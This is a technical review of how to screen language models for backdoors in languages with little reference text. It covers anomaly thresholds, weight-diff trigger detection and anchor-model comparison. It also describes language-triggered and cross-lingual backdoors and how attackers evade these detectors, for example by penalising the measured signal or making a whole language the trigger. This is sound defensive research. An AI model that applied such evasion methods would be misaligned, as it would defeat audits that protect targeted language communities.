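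The web lines that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues collected to test language identifiers could also serve as reference text. More than 80 volunteers labelled 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, 78 of which have more than 100 lines. The lines average about 215 characters, so they are closer in length to chat prompts than whole web pages are, and people wrote them in the language instead of translating them into it. But the researchers used existing identifiers to find candidate pages, so the lines over-represent the kinds of text those identifiers already recognise. Some volunteers ran out of pages to label because the identifiers had found so few in their language.

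Some widely spoken languages have only recently received their own collections of training text. Somali has roughly 25 million speakers and an active press, yet *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that nobody had previously released a separate Somali collection for training language models. Somali text was available only in multilingual collections, with little record of how it was selected. *SomaliWeb v1* documents each of its six processing stages, so an auditor can see what the filters removed and judge whether the remaining text resembles the text to be screened.

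Researchers can also lose access to existing text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention two collections that researchers may no longer use: JW300, a large multilingual collection of religious text, and a set of Twitter posts, which would have been one of the few sources of informal writing.

None of these checks can show that a text is free of triggers, because the auditor does not know what the trigger is. A nonsense word is unlikely to appear by chance in a few hundred Somali web pages, but a trigger such as a profession or a political topic could appear in many of them. Text older than the suspect model is somewhat safer because nobody could have written it with that model in mind, but an attacker can still choose a trigger that already occurs in old text.

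Scripture best meets the last requirement. An auditor can compare an online Bible with a printed edition, and an altered verse would stand out. A small Wikipedia has few editors to notice a change, and deliberate tampering with such sources is also a risk. The easiest text to trust is therefore often the least similar to what the auditor has to screen.

### Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian

Kazakh is written in Cyrillic in Kazakhstan but in Arabic script in China, and Mongolian is written in Cyrillic in Mongolia but in the traditional script in China. *MC2* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) found that CulturaX, a large multilingual collection of web text, listed 18 gigabytes of Kazakh and 12 of Mongolian in Cyrillic, and none of either in the scripts used in China. An auditor who counted text by language alone would think both languages were well supplied.

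CulturaX did contain some Kazakh in Arabic script, but it was mislabeled as Uyghur. The researchers checked the 654 websites that supplied the collection's Uyghur text and found that 16% of the data was in Kazakh or Arabic, whose scripts resemble Uyghur's. In OSCAR, another multilingual collection, the figure was 33%. An auditor using either collection would have set the Uyghur threshold partly on Kazakh text, while the Kazakh stratum appeared to be empty.

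Zhang and colleagues also sampled 100 Tibetan pages from CulturaX and found that 42 still had headers or footers. If a detector keeps only the last token's activations and a page ends in a footer, the score may reflect the footer more than the article.

To avoid mislabelling, the researchers listed suitable websites by hand and collected text only from those, using separate rules to extract articles from each site. They then added text from existing collections after correcting the labels. Their collection, MC2, is much larger than what was available before.

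| Language and script | CulturaX, with corrected Uyghur labels | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 718 MB | 2.2 GB |
| Uyghur, Arabic script | 338 MB | 736 MB |
| Kazakh, Arabic script | none listed | 937 MB |
| Mongolian, traditional script | none listed | 970 MB |

Even if the documents averaged 100 kilobytes, which is long for a news article, 937 megabytes would contain more than 9,000 documents, enough for a 0.1% target. But most of the collection is news, so it can support a threshold for Kazakh news much better than one for Kazakh chat or law.

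Converting Cyrillic Mongolian into the traditional script does not seem to be a safe way to get more reference text. Spellings in the two scripts don't correspond one to one, and the only open-source conversion tool that Zhang and colleagues could find made frequent errors. They trained one copy of a language model on 900 megabytes of converted text and another on the same amount of authentic text. The copy trained on authentic text steadily improved at predicting new authentic text, while the other got sharply worse. The experiment tested training rather than anomaly scores, but it suggests that a model could react quite differently to converted and authentic Mongolian.

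*CMHG* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds 100,000 news entries for generating headlines in Tibetan, and 50,000 each in Uyghur and traditional Mongolian. By number alone, these entries would allow a 0.01% target in all three languages, even with half of them set aside for fitting the score.

The origin of this text may matter as much as its quantity. Xu and colleagues work at Chinese universities, some of them at a Ministry of Education laboratory for ethnic languages and "security governance". Zhang and colleagues are at Peking University, and their sources include government websites. Nothing suggests that either group altered its text. But an auditor checking a Chinese model for a backdoor aimed at Uyghur or Tibetan users would be setting the threshold on text from institutions in the developer's own country. Those institutions probably collected little writing that criticises the Chinese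 government. If Uyghurs abroad write about politics in ways missing from the reference text, the screen may flag their ordinary messages, and a reviewer could mistake the unfamiliar subject for a trigger.

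## What can a defender do when a language has too little reference text?

At a 1% false-alarm target, a language with fewer than 99 clean texts gets an infinite threshold, so no text in that language is ever flagged. Separate thresholds were meant to end this kind of exemption, but here it returns without anyone choosing it. The language's false-alarm rate will be zero, which is easy to mistake for good performance.

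Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for a shortage of reference text on an activation-based backdoor screen. The evidence comes instead from studies of image classifiers, multiple-choice questions, translated text, and attempts to find backdoors in a model's weights.

### The options in the invented example

Suppose the auditor has only 40 clean texts in language B. As before, clean B texts score 16 on average with a standard deviation of 3, and a trigger adds 6 points. Reviewing each text takes two minutes.

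| Threshold for B | Clean B flagged | Triggered B caught | Review time per 1,000 clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own threshold, 1% target (infinite) | 0% | 0% | none |
| Highest of the 40 clean scores | 2.4% on average | about 44% | 50 minutes |
| Pooled threshold (18.5) | 20% | 88% | 7 hours |
| Borrowed from languages that score like B (23) | 1% | 37% | 20 minutes |
| Borrowed from languages that average 14 (21) | 5% | 63% | 1.6 hours |
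| Borrowed from languages that average 19 (26) | 0.04% | 9% | 1 minute |
| Own threshold, after collecting more text (23) | 1% | 37% | 20 minutes, plus the cost of the text |

The danger in borrowing is that the auditor may not know which of the three "borrowed" rows applies.

The simplest remedy is to accept more false alarms. With 40 reference texts, the lowest target false-alarm rate that gives a finite threshold is 1 in 41, or 2.4%. Even with that target, the true rate would exceed 5% about one time in eight.

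An auditor with only a few texts may also do better to use them in the score than to set the threshold. Feng and colleagues removed most of the false alarms on Swahili by adding 20 reference texts, which would have been too few to set a threshold at a 1% target. However, the auditor can't then use those texts to set or check the threshold.

### One threshold for several similar languages

Ding and colleagues developed a compromise between pooled and separate thresholds for image classifiers with hundreds of classes. Applied to languages, it has five steps:

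1. Randomly divide the clean texts into one part for grouping languages and another for setting thresholds.
2. In the first part, find the scores below which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of each language's texts fall, and the score for the target level, which is 99% for a 1% false-alarm rate.
3. Cluster languages whose lists of scores are similar, giving more influence to languages with more text.
4. In the second part, combine the texts of all the languages in each cluster and compute one threshold from them with the usual ranking rule.
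5. Use the pooled threshold for any language with too little text for step 2.

Their rule for choosing the number of clusters is designed to give at least 150 examples per cluster on average. With 100 languages, 40 texts in each and a 10% target, it would use 57% of the texts for grouping and form 11 clusters.

The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most α for each cluster as a whole. The same limit holds for each language if all the languages in the cluster have the same distribution of scores. If the share of texts that score at or below any given value differs by at most ε between any two of the languages, the rate in each language is at most α + ε.

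Ding and colleagues tested the method on four image collections with a coverage target of 90%, which corresponds to a 10% false-alarm rate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1,000 classes, a pooled threshold gave good coverage overall, but coverage was only 50.8% for water jugs, compared with 99.2% for flamingos. The table shows the average gap between a class's coverage and the target, in percentage points. In iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, some classes have far more images than others, just as some languages have far more text than others.

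| Examples per class, on average | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, pooled | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet, own thresholds | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, clustered | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| iNaturalist, pooled | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| iNaturalist, own thresholds | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| iNaturalist, clustered | 6.9 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Clustering helped most with 20 to 50 examples per class. With ten, it was barely better than pooling. Separate thresholds with ten examples left an average of 469 of the 663 classes possible for each iNaturalist image, and a screen that lenient would pass almost everything.

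These results are less encouraging at a 1% target because Step 2 then requires 99 texts per language in the grouping part alone. The languages with the least reference text would therefore go straight to the pooled threshold. An auditor could leave out the 99% score and cluster on the other five, which requires only nine texts per language. But the clusters would then reflect the middle of each language's distribution, while the threshold depends on the top 1%.

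*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by changing the classifier's training. That doesn't suit an auditor, who needs to examine the suspect model as it is.

### A language in the wrong cluster

Grouping B with languages that average 14 raises its false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, while grouping it with languages that average 19 lowers its detection rate from 37% to 9%. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it does not protect against the drop in detection, which the screen's output would not reveal.

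A difference in averages is easier to detect from a small sample than a difference in spread. With 20 texts, the auditor could estimate B's average to within about 1.3 points, but its standard deviation only to within about a third. A cluster with B's average but a standard deviation of 4 could therefore look like a good match. Its threshold would be about 25.3, which would catch only 14% of triggered B texts, even though ε is only about 7 percentage points. Distributions can therefore be close by this measure and still give very different detection rates.

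The auditor can check a borrowed threshold on clean B texts that were not used to choose it. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the threshold would flag three or more of 40 clean texts less than one time in a hundred, so three alarms would be good evidence that it is too low. No alarms would be weak evidence that it is right, because a threshold that is much too high would also raise none.

### Borrowing from a broader group

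A defender can instead decide in advance which broader group's threshold a small group will use. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arranged questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then difficulty levels. The model answered a question only if its uncertainty was below a threshold, and they aimed for at most 10% of its answers to be wrong. They removed any group with fewer than 30 examples, so its questions used the threshold of the next broader group.

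On a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random trials with a single threshold. With the tree, this never happened, but the model answered only 48% of questions instead of 85%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tree reduced the share of trials with error rates above 10% from 9% to zero, and the share of questions answered from 70% to 48%.

This hardly tested borrowing, because none of the groups was sparse. The science questions had no subject labels, and the researchers divided them by difficulty into three groups of similar size. On a harder set of questions with many subjects, the same two models either declined to answer anything or still exceeded the error limit in some group.

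Salem and colleagues' guarantee concerns wrong answers among those the model gives. An equivalent guarantee for a screen would concern missed triggers among the texts it passes, which an auditor can't measure without examples of the trigger. The tree could still be useful if the auditor changed two things about how they apply it.

In Salem and colleagues' method, a question that fails its own group's threshold is tested again against the broader group's threshold. In a screen that worked this way, a Somali text that exceeded the Somali threshold would pass if it fell below a broader group's higher threshold. The auditor should use a broader threshold only when the narrower one is missing.

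The method also divides the permitted chance of failure among all the groups so that all the thresholds are reliable at once. For a single group, 299 texts are enough for 95% confidence in a 1% rate. With 200 groups, 95% confidence in all the thresholds together would require 826 texts per group. An auditor may prefer to accept a few wrong thresholds.

Choosing the broader groups is harder. A defender could group Somali with related languages, with other languages in Latin script, or with news in every language. Oromo, a related language, also has little text, and the wider Afroasiatic family includes Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic, which all use other scripts. Sharing a script is not enough either, because Verma and colleagues found that Hindi in Latin letters had almost no language-specific units in common with English.

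*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) shows that, in six models, simple classifiers can use activations to distinguish languages at almost every layer. A group that combines languages will therefore contain texts that the model processes in recognisably different ways. These texts may still have similar anomaly scores, because two languages can lie in different directions from the average but at the same distance. An auditor can check whether a grouping works by testing it on languages with plenty of text, treating each in turn as if it had only 40 documents.

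Another method combines a language's few texts with text from many other languages. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives each group, here a language, the same total weight, however many examples it contains. Part of the small group's weight goes to its known scores, and the rest is assigned to infinitely high scores. The threshold is the score below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. With a target α of 1%, this requires roughly 100 other languages with more text than the small one, but very little text in the small language itself. The method uses half of the small language's texts to adapt the score, which in a screen could mean subtracting the language's estimated average.

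The guarantee is an average over groups. An average of 1% across 200 languages could mean that the screen flags everything in two languages and nothing in the other 198. The method also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its distribution of scores. That is doubtful for languages, because the model was probably trained least on those with little text online, and clean text in them may score higher as a result. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulations and US income data, where the assumption is easier to defend.

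### Commissioning, translating and generating text

Paying native speakers to write new text avoids these assumptions. If each message took 20 minutes to write, 299 messages would take about 100 hours, and a second subject would take another 100. Covering just one subject in each of the 642 language-script pairs with 100 documents or fewer in FineWeb2 would take about 64,000 hours.

Outsiders have little opportunity to tamper with commissioned text, but people who know they are writing for an audit may write more carefully than they would to a chatbot. The text should also come from many writers, since 299 messages by three people would mostly reflect how those three people write.

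Translation is cheaper, and some human translations already exist. The OLDI Seed collection has about 6,200 sentences from English Wikipedia in 44 languages. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) divided the Pashto version into 500 ten-sentence passages, which would be enough for a 1% target.

They also tested how easily a classifier could tell human translations from text originally written in the same language, using features of style such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. It was right more than 99% of the time in English, German, Spanish and Greek, and 87.5% of the time in Pashto. The lower figure for Pashto doesn't show that Pashto translations are more natural, because the original text came from Pashto Wikipedia, where some articles may themselves be translations. In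 a stricter test using speeches by confirmed native speakers, accuracy was 97% in German, 94% in English and 89% in Spanish.

A difference in style does not necessarily change an anomaly score. The closest evidence is in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, where Kunz (2026) trained small models on English text machine-translated from 24 languages. Every model was worse at predicting original English than a model trained on the same amount of original English. With 100 megabytes of training text, perplexity on web pages was 29 for the model trained on original English and between 38 and 79 for the others. The comparison somewhat favoured the model trained on original English, because its training text came from the same web collection as the test pages, but the others were also worse on news, travel guides and textbooks.

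If activations behave like perplexity, a score built on translations will tend to rate original text as unusual, and a threshold set on translations will raise too many false alarms. Kunz measured perplexity instead of activations, and studied translation into English, which is easier than translation into a small language. An auditor could test this directly in a language such as Swahili by comparing a threshold set on translations with one set on original text.

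Text generated by a language model may sound more natural than a translation. Valentini and colleagues' classifier labelled 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's German text as translated, and 38% of Llama 3.3's. It labelled a smaller share of the models' text as translated in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. However, the classifier assessed only style. Text generated by one language model may also be unusually predictable to another, so a threshold set on it could be too low for human writing. The auditor should also avoid generating reference text with the suspect model, because that text could contain the model's own triggers.

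Both translated and generated text are therefore best for a provisional threshold, which the auditor then checks on whatever original text is available.

### Translating the inputs

A defender could translate every input into English and use the English threshold, instead of translating reference text. This narrowed the gaps between languages in Yao and colleagues' study, but translation can remove a trigger phrase.

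*CL-Attack* (2024) describes a backdoor triggered by a particular mixture of languages within a text, and reports that translating the inputs was an effective defence. Translation removes the trigger, which is useful for someone who only wants to block attacks but could make a backdoored model look clean to an auditor.

Some triggers survive paraphrasing and translation. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested backdoors in models that write code for computer chips. Without a defence, the attacks worked about 89% of the time on average. When GPT-5 paraphrased the inputs, this fell to 24% on one benchmark. Paraphrasing an input, or translating it to another language and back, sometimes left the trigger intact and sometimes replaced the trigger word "security" with a word such as "safe". After a replacement, the attack still worked only if the model also reacted to similar words. A trigger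 based on the subject of a text should usually survive, because a good translation preserves the subject.

A defender can also run a text and its translation through the model and compare the answers. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes one such defence, which translates an English input into German and back and treats a large change in the answer as a sign of a trigger. The paper criticises this method for assuming too much about clean text and the form of the trigger. Small languages add another difficulty, because a model that understands Somali poorly may answer a Somali question and its English translation differently even when there is no backdoor.

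### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public base model that the auditor trusts, the auditor can subtract the base model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the suspect model's weights and examine what changed. This requires no text in the trigger's language.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the difference to look for the trigger. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

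σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

x(k) is the vector representing the token as it enters a given layer of the base model, ΔW is the change in a weight matrix applied to it, and the bars mean the length of the resulting vector. The average is over the matrices applied at that point in the layer. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the model responds to that token.

Any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens, so the raw values are not much use. In two clean models, these values correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its mean and standard deviation across several clean fine-tuned models, and reports the token that stands out most in the early layers. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors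 in two small models. The auditor does not have to run the suspect model, but does need about five clean fine-tuned models. Preparing the token representations for each base model takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

The method may work less well in small languages even though it needs no text in them. Khilar tested only English triggers and measured the token representations after English phrases. The method also discards candidates shorter than three letters, because short fragments would fill the top of the list. An Amharic trigger may consist entirely of such fragments, in which case the filter would remove all of it.

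The largest model in Khilar's tests had only half a billion parameters, and the method failed against attackers who planned for it. One attack trained the backdoor while penalising the quantity the method measures. The backdoor still worked every time, but the method no longer ranked any part of the trigger first.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for the hidden behaviour instead. Using a model with four billion parameters, they found the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's output and estimated which words those directions made more likely. For a backdoor that made the model talk about whales, the method should list words such as "whale". In 11 of 12 settings, their best version ranked a word that described the backdoor among its top ten. These included backdoors triggered by a subject, such as classical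 music, rather than a fixed word.

This approach could suit a small language better, since a Somali trigger might still produce behaviour that English words can describe. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test that. They also measured success by looking for words they had chosen in advance, but an auditor would have to pick out the important words from long lists. An attacker could hide the backdoor from this method by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text still worked after the reordering but failed against a different attack, and no single method withstood both attacks.

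When they looked for the trigger instead, they often found it near the top of the list. But it ranked just as high in a control model that had seen the same prompts in training and had no backdoor. An auditor who finds a suspicious word therefore still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

Both studies assume that the base model is clean. If a developer trained the suspect model from scratch, as large Chinese developers usually do, there may be no trusted base model to subtract. These methods can then check what other companies have added to the model, but not the original.

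### Pass, review or declare unaudited

If no threshold for a language is reliable enough, the auditor has to choose what to do with its texts.

Letting inputs in that language through unscreened takes no extra work, but leaves the language unprotected. Its users may already be less safe for other reasons. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 to 375 harmful prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

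Manual review can be practical because a language with little reference text often has few texts to screen. An auditor could read sixty documents in two hours. For a larger batch, the auditor can rank the texts by anomaly score and read the top 5%. For 1,000 texts, that means reading 50, which takes less than two hours. This method needs no threshold or clean reference text, and the number of alarms is fixed in advance. In language B, it would catch about 64% of triggered texts if they were rare in the batch.

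The difficulty with manual review is finding someone who reads the language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports an unsafe-response rate of 24% for one group of Yoruba prompts, based on six responses that a machine labelled and no Yoruba speaker checked. A reviewer who relied on machine translation could miss the trigger, for example if it was an odd spelling that the translation corrected.

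The third choice is to declare the model unaudited in that language. Gao followed this principle when testing a monitor for AI agents that use websites. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent clean cases for setting its threshold. That is enough to set a finite threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 10%, but 95% confidence in that rate would require at least 29. The monitoring policy therefore set no threshold, and Gao did not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

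When nobody can review a language, the auditor should label it unaudited by default, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for a clean result. If a company responds by blocking the language, its speakers lose access. The company could instead send their requests to a model it trusts more, or let the unaudited model answer questions but not run code or send messages. The auditor should list the unaudited languages in the audit results, along with any that have only a borrowed or provisional threshold, so that the company can decide which uses to allow.

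## Can a backdoor look normal within its own language?

A backdoor can look normal within its own language if the auditor's reference text triggers it. Each language's threshold is based on scores from the suspect model, so even untampered text can have backdoored activations. In the extreme case, the trigger is the language itself, such as Somali. Every Somali reference text then activates the backdoor, and the screen treats the backdoored activations as normal for Somali. A threshold set to flag 1% of Somali inputs still flags 1%, as it would in a clean model.

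The statistical guarantee still holds here. It limits how often the screen flags new text that resembles the reference text, and the trigger is common in both.

### When ordinary text activates the backdoor

A trigger can also be a topic or a profession that turns up in part of a language's text. Suppose a share p of the reference text activates the backdoor, and new text has the same mix. The threshold flags a share α of all text in the language. Even if every alarm were a triggered text, the detection rate could be no higher than

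α / p

If the screen is set to flag 1% of texts and 5% of texts contain the trigger, it can catch at most 20% of the triggered texts. A better anomaly score would not raise this limit.

The table applies this to the invented language B, where clean scores average 16 with a standard deviation of 3 and the backdoor adds 6 points.

| Share of B text that activates the backdoor | Threshold for a 1% target | Triggered texts flagged | Highest possible with any score |
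|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 23.0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1% | 23.4 | 32% | 100% |
| 5% | 24.9 | 17% | 20% |
| 20% | 26.9 | 5% | 5% |
| All | 29.0 | 1% | 1% |

Finer strata can make this worse. If politics makes up 5% of Somali text and activates the backdoor, a threshold for Somali as a whole could still flag as many as a fifth of the triggered texts. Giving Somali politics its own threshold lowers the detection rate to 1%, because all the reference text in that stratum also activates the backdoor. The more closely the strata match real kinds of text, the more likely one of them is to coincide with a trigger.

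A pooled threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If all B text activates the backdoor, the pooled threshold rises from 18.5 to about 24.5 and flags 20% of B texts, the same share as when the model is clean. The English threshold of 14.65 would flag 99% of B texts instead of 67%, but the auditor would need to know that 67% is normal to recognize the increase. The auditor can't measure that figure on the suspect model, because all B text activates the backdoor.

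A backdoor that responds to a whole language is easier to find by reading the model's answers, because the behaviour appears in every conversation in that language. A speaker who reads a few answers will notice it if it is obvious. It could stay hidden if it is subtle, such as slightly worse advice, or if the auditor has nobody who reads the language, which is most likely with small languages.

### Evidence that a language can be a trigger

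In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built backdoors triggered by the language of a prompt. They considered an attacker who wants to harm the speakers of one language while everyone else gets normal answers. In their tests, the backdoored models answered prompts in the targeted language with insults or wrong answers.

They began with models trained for a single task. Llama 3.1 8B and the older mBERT sorted news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Each backdoor used one of seven languages as its trigger: German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese or Korean. The backdoors worked on 96% to almost 100% of texts in the trigger language, and accuracy in English stayed within about one percentage point of a clean model's.

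The researchers then used German, French and Italian as triggers in four models that write answers to questions. On a set of common-sense questions, the backdoor worked 85% to 99% of the time. It almost never activated on English questions, except in one DeepSeek model with a German trigger, where it activated on 41% of them.

These backdoors often failed on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Across three chat models and six sets of questions, a version designed to work on any question had average success rates from 16% (in German on Qwen 2.5) to 89% (in French on a DeepSeek model). A language trigger can therefore be reliable on a known task, but is much less reliable in a general-purpose chatbot.

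There is little evidence from smaller languages. Wang and colleagues ran a wider test of twelve languages on Llama 3.1 8B, including some they had already used, such as Arabic and Portuguese. The backdoor's success rate was about 90% for most of the languages, but lower for Mongolian and Thai. They suggest that the model replaces many words in these two languages with a single "unknown" token, which leaves it little to learn from. That is doubtful, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer can break any word into bytes. Whatever the reason, a language the model handles badly may also be harder to use as a trigger.

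Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that deletes words that look out of place. Like an activation screen, it looks for something unusual within a text, but it checks words rather than activations. On mBERT, it reduced the success of an inserted trigger sentence by 23 points on news and 36 on film reviews, but that of the language triggers by only 1 to 12 points. An ordinary German sentence has no odd word to delete, and it may also have no odd activation when compared with German reference text.

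### Triggers that use the model's ordinary parts

A trigger phrase might also look normal if the model handles it with the same components it uses for harmless work. Lasnier and colleagues examined this in the Gaperon models, where a Latin phrase triggers a switch from English to French or German.

They looked at attention heads, which are the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. To find the heads that matter for a trigger, they used a technique called activation patching:

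1. Run the model on English passages followed by the real trigger, and record each head's average output.
2. Run it on passages followed by a fake trigger, which does not switch the language.
3. Replace one head's output in the second run with its average from the first.
4. Measure how much more likely the French or German continuation becomes.

They repeated this without a trigger, comparing passages in French or German with the same passages in English, to find the heads that normally carry the output language. They then compared the lists of the ten most influential heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

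Across models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. The shared heads also tended to produce similar outputs in the two situations. Lasnier and colleagues concluded that the triggers take over existing language components, and warned that detectors based on unusual activations may miss backdoors planted during a model's original training.

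The researchers did not run an anomaly detector, so the warning is a prediction. The overlap is also partial, as four to seven of each trigger's ten main heads were not among the main language heads. When the researchers disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at continuing in German, with or without the trigger. Disabling them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had seen so much French in training that they had other ways to produce it. All the languages in the study use Latin script.

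One counter-argument favours screening each language separately, though nobody appears to have tested it. A component that is ordinary overall can still behave unusually for the text being read. If a trigger makes the model produce French-like activations while it reads English, those activations may be rare among English reference texts but would be common in a pooled set with plenty of French. An auditor who screens English against English might therefore catch a trigger that multilingual screening would miss.

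If the anomaly score measures distance from the average of English and French together, an English text with partly French activations could lie between the two clusters and score low. No English threshold would then catch it. The auditor would have to compute the averages and covariances, as well as the threshold, from English text alone.

A second study of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model suggests that triggered text does not look French at every layer. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish French activations from English ones. The classifiers correctly labelled real French at every layer. They mostly labelled English text with the French trigger as English through the middle and later layers, then as French at the last of the 32 layers.

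The trigger's signal was nevertheless present at every layer. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activations of the prompt's last token at any layer, the model stopped switching to French. The signal seems to travel in a form that differs from ordinary French, and the last layer turns it into French words. They warn that a detector that checks the middle layers for signs of another language would miss this trigger. The signal's exact form is uncertain, because the model had no stable direction for French in many of those layers.

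An anomaly score is not specific to French, so this result could help it. If English text hardly varies in the direction that carries the signal, the Mahalanobis distance will give that direction a lot of weight. But the signal could also be too small to stand out from the normal variation among English texts, and the study did not measure this. The choice of layer matters in either case, since an auditor looking for French-like activations should look near the end of the model. The researchers always put the trigger at the end of the prompt, where a detector that reads only the last token would find it. More text after the trigger could weaken the signal at the last token.

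### Looking for the backdoor in a larger language

If a backdoor planted in a small language such as Somali also works in a larger one such as English, an auditor who can't screen Somali properly could still find it by screening English, where reference text is plentiful.

Backdoors sometimes spread between languages. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) added harmful examples in one or two languages to a model's training data and tested whether the backdoor worked in others, with the trigger sentence translated. In one experiment, a backdoor planted in the multilingual model BLOOM using Portuguese and Vietnamese examples worked 71% of the time on average across 12 languages, and more than 98% in several, including English, Russian and Chinese. On the much larger GPT-4o, their attack succeeded 99% of the time on average across 26 languages.

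Other models gave very different results. In *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three models to rate how toxic a text is, and planted a backdoor in one language at a time. The trigger was the meaningless string "cf", which made the models rate harmless text as toxic. The table shows how often the backdoor worked when they planted it in English or Hindi. The other languages tested were Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese.

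| Model | Planted in English: success in English | Success in the other five languages | Planted in Hindi: success in Hindi | Success in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 99% | 83% to 100% | 87% | 0.4% to 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3% to 45% | 64% | 5% to 36% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 51% | 0.6% to 2% | 87% | 0.2% to 1% |

In Gemma, the backdoor spread from English to Hindi 93% of the time but hardly ever from Hindi to any other language. An auditor who screened only the European languages would have missed a Hindi backdoor in both Gemma and Aya. The auditor needs the backdoor to spread from a smaller language to a larger one, and these results suggest that this may be the less likely direction.

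Small changes in training also affected how well backdoors spread between languages. The figures in the table come from models in which 3.3% of the training examples carried the trigger. When Beniwal and colleagues raised this to 4.2%, Gemma's English backdoor worked at most 2.4% of the time in the other languages. Model size might matter too. He, Wang and colleagues found that more powerful models were more susceptible to spread, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found no spread in models of one to four billion parameters. Finding nothing in English therefore gives an auditor little information about Somali.

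Beniwal and colleagues left small languages for future work. Hindi was the least European language they tested, but it has hundreds of millions of speakers and a great deal of digital text. It is unknown whether a backdoor planted in Somali or Tibetan would spread to English.

Even when a backdoor spreads to a larger language, the auditor still has to find it there. A string such as "cf" can occur in any language, but a Somali phrase won't occur in ordinary English text, and the auditor doesn't know which English phrase would have the same effect. A backdoor triggered by a common topic would be easier to find in English text. The activations must also be unusual for the larger language. Beniwal and colleagues found that the internal representations of texts with the trigger stayed close to those of clean texts, so a score based on distance may miss them, though they did not test one.

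A backdoor's spread to other languages can't help detect it when the trigger is the language itself. Such a backdoor must stay inactive in other languages. If it also activated in English, it would no longer single out the speakers of one language, and far more people could notice it.

### Comparing the suspect with an anchor model

The auditor could instead judge what is normal using a separate anchor model, which is assumed to be clean and so should process Somali without the backdoor. But any two models differ in many harmless ways, so directly comparing their activations would show large differences everywhere.

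Haselhorst and colleagues reduce the harmless differences by training the anchor to imitate the suspect, a method they call activation-matched finetuning. They run both models on ordinary prompts and adjust the anchor until its activations resemble the suspect's at every layer. The ordinary prompts should not contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. For a new prompt x, the anomaly score is the remaining difference, or residual:

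s(x) = sum over layers l of ‖a_l(x) − b_l(x)‖

Here a_l(x) and b_l(x) are the anchor's and the suspect's activations for the last token at layer l, and the bars mean the length of the difference. Another version of the score compares only the directions of the two activations. This version usually separated triggers more sharply.

The researchers used the method on eight models with planted backdoors and several with other hidden behaviours. They scored the same 5,180 prompts on every model, in 518 groups of ten, such as "multiple-choice questions" or "discussing education policy". Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without access to the triggers, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor.

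With the direction-based score, prompts containing the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above harmless ones. The researchers also scored the method's ranking of the 518 groups on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. Rankings for the backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Prompts similar to the trigger often scored high as well. One backdoor responded only to users obsessed with Harry Potter, but ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average.

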